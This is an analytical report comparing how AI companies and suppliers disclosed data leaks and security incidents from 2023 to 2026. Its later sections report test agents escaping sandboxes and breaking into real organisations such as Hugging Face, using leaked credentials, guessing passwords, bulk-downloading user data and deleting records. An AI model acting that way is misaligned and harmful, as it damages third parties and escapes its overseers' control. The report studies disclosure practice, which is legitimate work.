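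OpenAI published this explanation by 24 March, the date of a company post reproduced in ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information* (2023). It had contacted the users it thought were affected, sent a fix to the software's maintainers, and added checks that data matched the user requesting it.

OpenAI could not have kept the leak of chat titles secret, because users had seen them. Few people would have noticed the exposed payment details, and a less forthcoming company might have explained only the titles. OpenAI looked further, found the more serious payment leak and disclosed it.

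### The Italian fine

OpenAI had told its users and the public about the leak, but Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, alleged that the company never notified it. The Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes.

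In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The missing notification was one of five charges listed in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard the case. The others concerned the legal basis for training on personal data, the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The judgment gives only the total fine, not the amount for the missing notification. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

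EU law allows 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach. If counted from 20 March, that period ended on 23 March, the day before OpenAI's post. The company might have argued that it became aware of the payment exposure later, or that the leak was so small that it posed too little risk to require notification. It contested the notification charge in court, and also challenged the Garante's view that EU data-protection law had applied to it since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

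The court never ruled on either point. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. When a company handles personal data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment normally takes the lead. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had begun formal proceedings less than three weeks before that date but issued the fine almost nine months after it.

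The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before Ireland took over. A notification deadline missed in March 2023 would be a clear example. The court rejected this argument, partly because an authority would have to classify the violation before knowing whether it had the power to decide the case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national authorities, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has been made.

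ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) thought the fine might be disproportionate but the underlying findings were hard to contest, giving the legal basis, transparency and age checks as examples. The examples did not include the missing notification, the charge that matters most here, so the commentary is weak support for it.

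OpenAI did not have to pay the fine while the case was pending, because the court suspended it in March 2025 in return for a guarantee of the full amount. The judgment cancelled that guarantee. The court's full reasoning became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Garante's page for its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), now carries a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the text because of the judgment. The notice does not mention a further appeal, which could go to Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione (2026), which has heard a challenge to a Milan court's ruling in another case about a Garante penalty.

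The notification charge may not be before any authority. Unless a higher court revives the fine, Ireland is the obvious place to decide the charge, but the Garante had sent the Irish authority only its files on violations it considered continuing and kept those on violations it considered complete.

### Comparing the two decisions

| | Forum intrusion | ChatGPT leak |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | OpenAI's own | Customers' |
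| Visible to users | No | Chat titles, yes; payment details, rarely |
| Legal duty | None known | In the EU, a report to the authority unless risk was unlikely |
| Whom OpenAI told | Staff and board | Affected users and the public |

The table suggests three possible reasons OpenAI disclosed the leak. The company may have felt that it owed its customers the truth, been unable to hide the fault, or faced legal pressure. None of these applied to the intrusion, so comparing the two cases cannot show which mattered.

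The law is the least convincing explanation for what OpenAI disclosed. Names, partial card numbers and expiry dates do not typically trigger US breach-notification laws, so OpenAI probably told many American customers more than it had to. If the Garante was right, the company also failed to make the report that the law most clearly required. A company acting mainly out of legal caution would have been more likely to notify the regulator and say less to the public.

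Another weakness of the comparison is that the intrusion is known only because people talked about it. OpenAI may have had other intrusions that it disclosed only to the FBI or to nobody, so these two cases cannot show whether its silence in April 2023 was typical. Later incidents can help separate the influence of customers' interests on disclosure from that of visibility.

### Mixpanel, November 2025

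Mixpanel was a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. On 9 November 2025 it discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset. It told OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and handed over a copy of the stolen data on 25 November. The next day OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) and began notifying the people affected.

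The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI told users about the theft, which they could not have seen for themselves, and warned that criminals might use the information to write convincing fraudulent messages. This suggests that OpenAI is willing to announce incidents users cannot see when the data belongs to customers.

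But OpenAI would have struggled to keep this incident quiet, because Mixpanel knew about it, as did other affected customers. The incident was also easier to disclose because the intruder had entered a supplier's systems, and OpenAI could truthfully say that its own had not been breached. OpenAI announced in the same notice that it had stopped using Mixpanel.

ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* (2025) quotes Jake Moore of the security company ESET praising OpenAI for alerting users quickly when many organisations try to keep such incidents "under the radar". OpenAI gave notice one day after it received the data, but up to about two and a half weeks after Mixpanel's first warning. It may not have known whom to notify until the data arrived.

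The notice was also incomplete. It originally described the people affected as users of OpenAI's service for developers, and ITPro reported that the company stressed that general ChatGPT users were not affected. On 19 December, OpenAI added that the breach had also reached a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified those people at the same time as everyone else. If so, the public account was slightly wrong for 23 days, although the affected users had been correctly informed from the start.

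A 2026 incident shows that OpenAI also discloses attacks when it needs its users to act, not only when customers' data is lost. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes an attack that reached the company through software made by others. Customers' passwords and keys were safe, but the attack affected the signing keys that prove an app really comes from OpenAI. The company had to replace the certificates, and Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June 2026 to keep them working. OpenAI could hardly have asked them to do so without giving a reason.

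### Fireworks AI, autumn 2026

Fireworks disclosed both of its intrusions, even though it had more to lose from publicity than OpenAI did in the Mixpanel case, because the intruders had entered its own systems. Claims Journal reported that Fireworks was also in talks to raise money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

In early October 2026, Fireworks announced that someone had used its internal credentials to get into some customer accounts. Its investigation later found that the intrusion had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, passwords or keys, datasets and unfinished models. By then, Fireworks had been breached a second time, through an outside company that hosted some of its machines. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks detected suspicious activity on 24 October, the day these intruders got in. It told its partners nine days later and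 published a statement on 9 November, 16 days after detecting the activity.

Those nine days mattered to Uber's drivers and Notion's customers. Uber had given Fireworks access to some of its data and had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers that intruders had taken personal information, including their addresses, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers. Most of those drivers had probably never heard of Fireworks. The intruders also took transcripts of Notion customers' conversations with its AI. UA.News reports that most of the transcripts had no direct link to an account, but they contained everything people had typed, which could include passwords.

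Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told its customers on 30 October that they might be affected, three days before Fireworks notified its partners. An intruder had obtained a key that Cursor gave Fireworks, and then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious add-on. Cursor may have noticed this itself or learned of it through the October investigation. Either way, Fireworks could not have controlled when the news came out, because its customers had their own evidence and their own users to warn.

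This gives a supplier a strong practical reason to disclose even when its contracts and the law do not clearly require it. OpenAI did not face that pressure in 2023, when only its own staff and the hacker had evidence of the theft. The unfinished models that intruders reached at Fireworks belonged to customers, who needed to know. Those models were also trade secrets, and probably more useful to a thief than a forum discussion, so the sensitivity of the material does not explain the difference.

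## Exposures found by outsiders: DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek left records of its users' conversations open to the internet in January 2025. Unlike Fireworks' customers, who could see some of the damage from the intrusions there for themselves, DeepSeek's users could learn of the exposure only because the security company Wiz published its findings. DeepSeek does not appear to have said anything about it in public.

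### How Wiz found the database

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was at the top of Apple's US download chart. In TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*, Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said this rapid adoption led his team to examine the company's security. The team started with DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation. Two addresses led to a database that required no password, which Wiz wrote that it found within minutes.

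The database ran on ClickHouse, free software for searching very large tables. ClickHouse stores each column separately, so it can scan one column across millions of rows without reading the others. Companies often use it for logs, the running records of a program's activity. An engineer can find out almost instantly how many requests failed in the past hour.

Logs are sensitive because they record the detail engineers need to trace a fault. If a chatbot fails on a question, the most useful log entry includes the question. Logs can therefore contain text that users typed and keys that programs exchanged, gathered from many systems. A company may guard its account records carefully and still copy some of the same information into a log.

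DeepSeek's log had more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. They included chat histories in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, which let a customer's program log in to the company's service. Anyone who reached the database had full control of it and could read, change or delete entries. Wiz warned that, depending on the settings, a visitor might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server.

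Wiz did not test that possibility, but its researchers evidently read some entries. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, they reported that the user prompts they viewed were in Chinese, but thought there might be prompts in other languages too.

### From discovery to publication

Wiz was unsure whom to tell at DeepSeek, which reportedly had no public relations staff, so its researchers wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could connect with the company. Nobody replied, but the database was closed within half an hour, Silicon UK reports. According to Satter's Reuters report, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said it took "less than an hour". CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* says it took hours. Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

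CyberScoop reported that Wiz found the database "earlier this month" but gave no date. If the excitement about R1 prompted the search, Wiz found the database no earlier than 20 January and published within nine days. Researchers often give the owner of flawed software about 90 days to fix it, because the fix then has to reach everyone who uses it. Wiz had less reason to wait, since closing a single database immediately kept new visitors out.

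All of these reports rely on Wiz's statements and screenshots for the number of entries in the database and their contents. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment from CyberScoop or Communications of the ACM. The database's closure soon after Wiz's messages is good evidence that it was real and that DeepSeek controlled it, but does not confirm what it contained.

### What DeepSeek told users and regulators

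A search of English-language sources found no public statement from DeepSeek about the database, no notice to users and no report to a regulator. The search did not cover Chinese sources, where a notice to Chinese users would most likely have appeared.

DeepSeek did speak publicly about another security problem on 28 January, the day before Wiz published. It said that it was the victim of a "large-scale malicious attack", according to *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025). The attack had forced it to pause new registrations, so anyone trying to sign up could see that something was wrong.

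OpenAI's two decisions in 2023 leave unclear whether companies disclose incidents because they affect customers or because customers can see them. DeepSeek's database held customers' data, but customers could not see that it was exposed, and the company gave no known notice. This suggests that visibility mattered more, at least at DeepSeek. Embarrassment could also explain why DeepSeek disclosed the attack on its service but not, as far as is known, the database it had left open itself.

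Customers whose API keys were in the log needed a warning because someone who copied a key could have used DeepSeek's service at the customer's expense until the customer or DeepSeek cancelled the key. DeepSeek could have cancelled the keys without explaining why, but neither Wiz nor the news reports indicate whether it did.

It is harder to know whether DeepSeek told a regulator, because such reports are usually confidential. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to report leaks of personal information to the authorities, but not to publish the report. In Europe, DeepSeek's own legal position makes a report unlikely.

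Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January. It asked what personal data the company collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, according to the summary in Garante privacy's *IA* (2025). It also asked whether DeepSeek stored the data in China and what it used to train its models. None of the published questions concerned a breach, and Wiz had not yet announced one.

DeepSeek replied on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to it. A company that takes this view has no reason to notify a European regulator of a breach. If the GDPR did apply and the log included Europeans' conversations, DeepSeek might have had to report the exposure even if only Wiz had accessed the log, because Wiz had no authorisation to read those conversations.

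On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and it called the company's reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites the GDPR's article on security because DeepSeek stored data in China. It does not mention the open database, which Wiz had disclosed a day earlier, or accuse DeepSeek of failing to report a breach. The Garante opened a wider investigation at the same time, which could have covered both points. Ireland's regulator also asked DeepSeek how it processed personal data, according to Nolan.

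The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek* reported in February 2025 that South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had sent DeepSeek a letter about its handling of personal information. In April, the commission recommended that DeepSeek delete prompts it had transferred to another company, Volcano, and strengthen the security of its systems for processing personal data, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

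Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also agreed to follow Korean guidelines requiring companies to delete web pages that expose details such as phone numbers or bank accounts. These measures could make another open database less likely, but they would not help users find out whether a stranger had copied their conversations from the old one.

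### What only DeepSeek could find out

The earliest log entry, dated 6 January, does not show when the database became publicly accessible. DeepSeek might have started filling it that day and exposed it by mistake two weeks later. It might also have been exposed long before 6 January if DeepSeek routinely deleted old entries, as many companies do to save space.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone copied the data. Luttwak believed that others had found the database, since it was so easy to find. His belief is reasonable because many people scan the internet for open databases, but Wiz reported no evidence that anyone else had found this one.

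DeepSeek's access logs could contain evidence that someone copied the data, and only a complete set of them could rule copying out. A server can record each visitor's address, the time, the query and the amount of data it sent back. A request for the whole table from an unfamiliar address would be strong evidence of copying. Stolen conversations offered for sale would also prove it, but a spy or a rival company would have kept them private, so the absence of a sale proves little.

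Even DeepSeek may not have reliable records of who accessed the database. It might have kept none, or kept them in the same database, where an intruder with full control could have deleted them. Records held separately, for example by a company that carried the server's traffic, would be more reliable.

### Where outside reporting fails

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher gives the owner time to fix the problem and then publishes the finding, so the company does not decide whether it becomes public. DeepSeek could choose how quickly to close the database and whether to give its own account, but it could not keep the exposure secret by staying silent.

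The practice depends on the warning reaching someone who will act on it. Wiz had to guess at contact addresses for DeepSeek. Companies can prevent this problem by publishing a contact for security reports. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a warning went to one employee and the leak continued.

The employee had left a private key in code on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitGuardian, which scans public code for leaked keys, sent the employee an automated alert on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). xAI told GitGuardian to use its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub.

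The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and some models that seemed to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, was the first to publicise the leak, in a LinkedIn post that caught GitGuardian's attention. The post apparently led GitGuardian, which had already sent an automated alert, to contact xAI's security team. Caturegli saw no indication that the key exposed users' data, so xAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone.

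KrebsOnSecurity published its report on 1 May, 60 days after the alert to the employee and one day after the message to the security team. xAI did not respond to the site's questions. The site reported that the code was removed but not that xAI cancelled the key. Anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it until it was cancelled. KrebsOnSecurity later reported that Marko Elez had accidentally published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models.

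A company can also repair a flaw promptly and tell nobody. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing firm AppSecure, discovered that Meta's chatbot let a logged-in user read other people's prompts and the answers to them. Meta's servers gave each prompt a number and did not check whether the user requesting a prompt by its number was allowed to see it. Hodkasia said the numbers were easy to guess, so someone could have collected prompts in bulk with a program.

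Hodkasia reported the flaw on 26 December 2024, and Meta fixed it on 24 January 2025 and paid him $10,000. The public heard about it in July, when he told TechCrunch (AI Incident Database, *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content*, 2025). Dissent relayed TechCrunch's report on 16 July (*Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content*, 2025). Nearly six months had passed since the repair, so protecting users from the flaw no longer justified silence.

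Meta confirmed the fix when TechCrunch asked and said it had found "no evidence of abuse". Meta can examine its own records, so it is better placed to make that claim than Wiz was. If its search was thorough, it had some reason to think that notifying users would only worry them. But Meta did not describe what it had checked, and TechCrunch does not mention any notice to users.

The public might never have heard of the flaw if Hodkasia had kept quiet. A researcher may stay quiet after accepting a payment, for fear of a lawsuit or from loss of interest. Some bug bounty programmes also require the company's consent before a researcher publishes, so the company again decides whether the flaw becomes public.

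### How typical the case is

Wiz published a broader study of leaked keys and passwords in November 2025. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) credits the study to Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy. They started with the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, and left out the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the rest, or about thirty companies.

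The rate is high partly because Wiz searched thoroughly. Its researchers looked through old versions and deleted copies of code, and checked employees' personal pages as well as the companies' official ones. They found a leak connected to a company with 14 members on GitHub and no public code. A single leaked key was enough for a company to count, so the study does not show that two-thirds of these companies had an exposure as serious as DeepSeek's open database.

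Some of the leaks were serious, however. At one company, a key in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys belonging to employees exposed training data. Wiz did not name the company because it lacked permission. It had named DeepSeek without receiving any reply, and it does not explain the difference. Of the companies with leaks, Wiz names only LangChain and ElevenLabs in the study, and both fixed the problem promptly. Customers of the other companies on the list cannot tell from the study whether their supplier was affected.

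Almost half of Wiz's reports either failed to reach the affected company or received no response, so DeepSeek's failure to reply appears fairly ordinary. Wiz does not give the number of reports or separate undelivered messages from ignored ones. A company that does not reply may still fix the leak, as DeepSeek did when it closed its database without answering Wiz.

DeepSeek fixed its exposure much faster than Meta or xAI did. Meta took 29 days, but changing how a large service checks permissions is usually harder than closing a database. xAI's delay is harder to excuse, because removing a key from public code and cancelling it should also be quick. None of the three companies is known to have announced its exposure before an outsider did.

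Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Both its DeepSeek post and its study end by offering readers a product demonstration. AppSecure and GitGuardian also sell security services. Because these companies benefit from publicity, they have a reason to describe flaws in alarming terms, but also to disclose flaws that the owners would rather keep quiet.

The same interest affects which exposures become public. DeepSeek was among the most talked-about companies in the world that week, and an open database at an obscure start-up would have brought Wiz far less attention. Researchers who scan from outside can also find only what a company has left publicly accessible. They could not have found the 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum by scanning, because the forum was not open to the public.

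## Model break-ins during testing in 2026 and when each company announced them

The organisations that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 had a chance to notice the break-ins themselves, unlike DeepSeek's users. Hugging Face noticed within days. Others learned of the break-ins only when the model's developer told them, so the developer and its testing firm decided when the public found out.

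### Hugging Face and OpenAI

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking exercises escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

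Hugging Face concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that AI agents had carried out the entire attack, but it did not know whose agents they were. The agents might have used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model with no safeguards. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the attack, still without identifying who was responsible.

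That day OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced it one day later, on 21 July.

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI could still have kept its own part in it secret, but perhaps not for long. Hugging Face had detailed logs, the police knew about the attack, and the agents had used outside services that might have kept records. The agents had also taken the solutions to a test of AI hacking skills, which would have led investigators to suspect someone running that test. OpenAI therefore had a practical reason to come forward before anyone identified it.

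OpenAI nevertheless disclosed facts that Hugging Face could not easily have learned from its own records. The models had first broken out of OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. One was an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model OpenAI named.

OpenAI was less clear about how it found out. Its announcement said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the company has since claimed that it learned of the activity only when Hugging Face told it. Both can be true if the team traced the attack to OpenAI's machines after the warning. But readers in July would probably have taken the announcement to mean that OpenAI's monitoring had detected it.

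In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four other online services, and into a few more accounts during other tests. Hugging Face had not reported these break-ins, so OpenAI could have kept them to itself more easily than its role in the main attack. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners but did not name the services.

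The update named Artifactory, the program whose previously unknown flaw the agents had used to get out. A week earlier, OpenAI had described it only as third-party software and said it was working with the maker on a patch. Withholding the name at that stage is consistent with coordinated disclosure.

The fullest accounts came on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. Rescana, a security company, lists three documents from that day: OpenAI's findings and technical report, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had said in July that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, would publish the terms of their engagement so that readers could judge how independent the review was.

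In a lawsuit he filed in November, California's attorney general said the public did not know the full extent of OpenAI's violations because of the company's "lack of transparency", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI cited the August reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort". The reports are good evidence that OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face hack, but weaker evidence that it was open about its other incidents, since it was still finding new ones in September as it reviewed its agents' past activity.

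Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority over certain powerful AI systems, Buie-Moltz reports. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the Darden School, warned that companies might hide problems if they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. Other developers could see the political reaction before deciding how to handle their own incidents. Anthropic began looking for similar incidents the day the bill was introduced.

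### The misunderstanding at Irregular

Anthropic's search led to Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States. Several competing developers use it to test their most advanced models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the relevant exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

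Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, although the machines the model used did have access. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies but did not explain what each had believed. It said neither had known about the open connection.

Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and promises that in future it will document each test's settings and agree them with the client. The most likely explanation is that the companies had no clear written agreement on whether these machines should be online, and that neither checked the connection before the tests began.

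The open connection was much more dangerous because Irregular had mistakenly given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. Irregular's background check had missed the match. A model that failed to reach its target inside the test environment could therefore find a real company with the same name on the internet.

Irregular wrote that such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help because they also flag the attacks that a model is supposed to carry out in the exercise. This helps explain why nobody noticed, but a testing firm should have expected the difficulty. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec called it a problem to solve "before offering your testing services" in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

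### When the four developers learned and spoke

On 18 September Irregular confirmed that it had told the affected developers about the break-ins in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic's dates, however, show that it warned Irregular. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, had found three incidents among 141,006 runs by the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July.

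OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Irregular notified Google at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Meta does not appear to have given a date.

| Developer | When it learned | Public disclosure | What it disclosed | Unprompted? | Named those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Break-ins at three organisations by three models | Yes, after a review that OpenAI's announcement prompted | No |
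| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | A break-in at one website | Yes, but after Anthropic had named Irregular | No |
| Meta | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August | A break-in at one company | Unclear | Not as far as is known |
| Google | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies | No, after a Wall Street Journal report | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days to publish. OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers, though it did not identify them. OpenAI could have expected questions anyway, because Anthropic had named Irregular five days earlier and journalists could ask who else used the firm.

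It is less clear whether Meta volunteered its incident. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) linked to a Wall Street Journal report and wrote that Meta had confirmed Irregular's involvement, so the newspaper may have reported the incident first.

An Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify the affected organisations, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. There is a fair case for anonymity, since naming a company could point other attackers to its weak security, and the company never agreed to take part in the test. Hugging Face is publicly known as a victim because it named itself. But customers of an unnamed company depend on it to tell them about the break-in, which it can do only once it knows.

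Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and tried to contact the three organisations on the Monday. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third when it published. At one organisation, a model had got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. If those rows included personal data covered by the GDPR, that organisation would have had 72 hours from receiving Anthropic's message to notify a regulator.

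### Google's and Meta's explanations

Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. When it confirmed the break-ins, it was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

News reports differ slightly on why Google had not announced the break-ins by its model, Gemini. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Qazinform adds that Google did not consider the behaviour to be misalignment. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, says the reason was that Gemini had done no damage. All three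 explanations depend on Google's claim that Gemini stopped each time.

By then Gemini had already got into all three companies' systems by guessing a password at one and using credentials it found online at the other two. For those companies, these were intrusions whatever the model did next. Whether Gemini was misaligned matters to Google and AI safety researchers, but it does not determine whether a company's customers should hear about an intrusion.

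Anthropic, by contrast, published a very similar case, in which a research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. It was one of three incidents that Anthropic published together. SB 53 did not require developers to report the break-ins, so each applied its own standard.

By Google's account, it decided against disclosing the incidents publicly but made sure the three affected companies knew. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google also notified authorities. In August, The Record reported that neither Irregular nor its known customers would say whether they had told regulators. The news reports give no date for either of Google's notices, so it is unclear whether the three companies heard in July or not until September.

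Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced cyberattack, according to ETV Bharat. This addresses how serious the incident was but does not explain the timing. If Irregular told Meta in late July, however, the delay was probably not much more than a week.

### What Irregular left out

The Record asked Irregular in early August whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details", Martin reported on 7 August. Irregular later said it had already told Google about the Gemini break-ins by then.

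A week after Martin's article, Irregular published its own post, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented, but this wording would naturally have led readers to think they knew every developer involved. Further down, Irregular wrote that it had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures, which was closer to the truth but easy to miss.

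Irregular also traced the issue to a single test scenario, though Anthropic had reported three, and argued that the developers' announcements did not describe materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He also criticised the lack of dates and of claims an outsider could check. The Record complained that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties knew. Irregular does state on its site that it made sure they knew, but it gives no dates.

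Irregular had a respectable reason to stay quiet, since a testing firm handles its clients' unreleased models and competing developers would be reluctant to hire one that talked about their failures. Irregular said it had waited out of respect for its customers' own processes, and did not cite a contract.

This kind of confidentiality can hide a shared fault even if everyone keeps to the agreement. Each developer knows about its own break-ins, while the supplier knows that several developers have the same problem. If the supplier lets each client decide whether to speak, the break-ins look unrelated to the public, which may hear about only some of them.

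This can also lead people to draw the wrong lesson. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that four separate losses of control would mainly be evidence about what models can do, whereas a single faulty test environment mainly concerns how developers manage their suppliers.

The affected organisations are hard to count for the same reason. The announcements in the table add up to eight break-ins, excluding another incident that Anthropic reported in September. But Irregular wrote that models from a few of its customers were involved in the incident with the real website. If Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models all broke into that site, the eight break-ins affected six organisations, or five if Meta's model did too.

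Irregular could have given the number of affected clients without naming them, but that would have done little to protect Google, because only a few companies build such models and three had already come forward. It would be better to settle this in the contract before anything goes wrong. The supplier and its clients could agree on a common publication date, as researchers and software makers do in coordinated disclosure. After that date, the supplier could describe the fault in full.

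Unlike Fireworks' customers, at least two of the organisations affected by Irregular's tests had noticed nothing, so they could not press Irregular or the developers to disclose what had happened.

### Anthropic's fourth incident

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a break-in that its July review had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to search its test records because it wanted to publish quickly, and the agent had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR's planned review. In one of them, an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in in January, during a test built by the same partner.

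About eight months passed between the break-in and its disclosure, but Anthropic knew about it for at most 39 days of that time. Preparing for the planned outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones.

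Anthropic also revisited the three incidents from July in its September report, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* noted. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic acknowledged it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs.

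It also disclosed that the model that attacked the similarly named company had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but not the deletion.

The account published within six days was therefore wrong on one important point and incomplete on another. It still gave OpenAI, Meta and Google early public notice of the problem, and Anthropic later corrected it publicly. But readers who saw only the July post would have underestimated the harm to that company.

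One of Anthropic's experiments also weakens Google's case for staying silent. Researchers restarted the research model, which had stopped its attack, from earlier points in the incident. It usually carried on attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. Three occasions are too few to show that Gemini stopped because its safety training is reliable, though that may be the reason. To judge, outsiders would need Google's test records and ideally similar repeats.

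### The UK institute's report

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same week that Anthropic was reviewing its records. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which agents had internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

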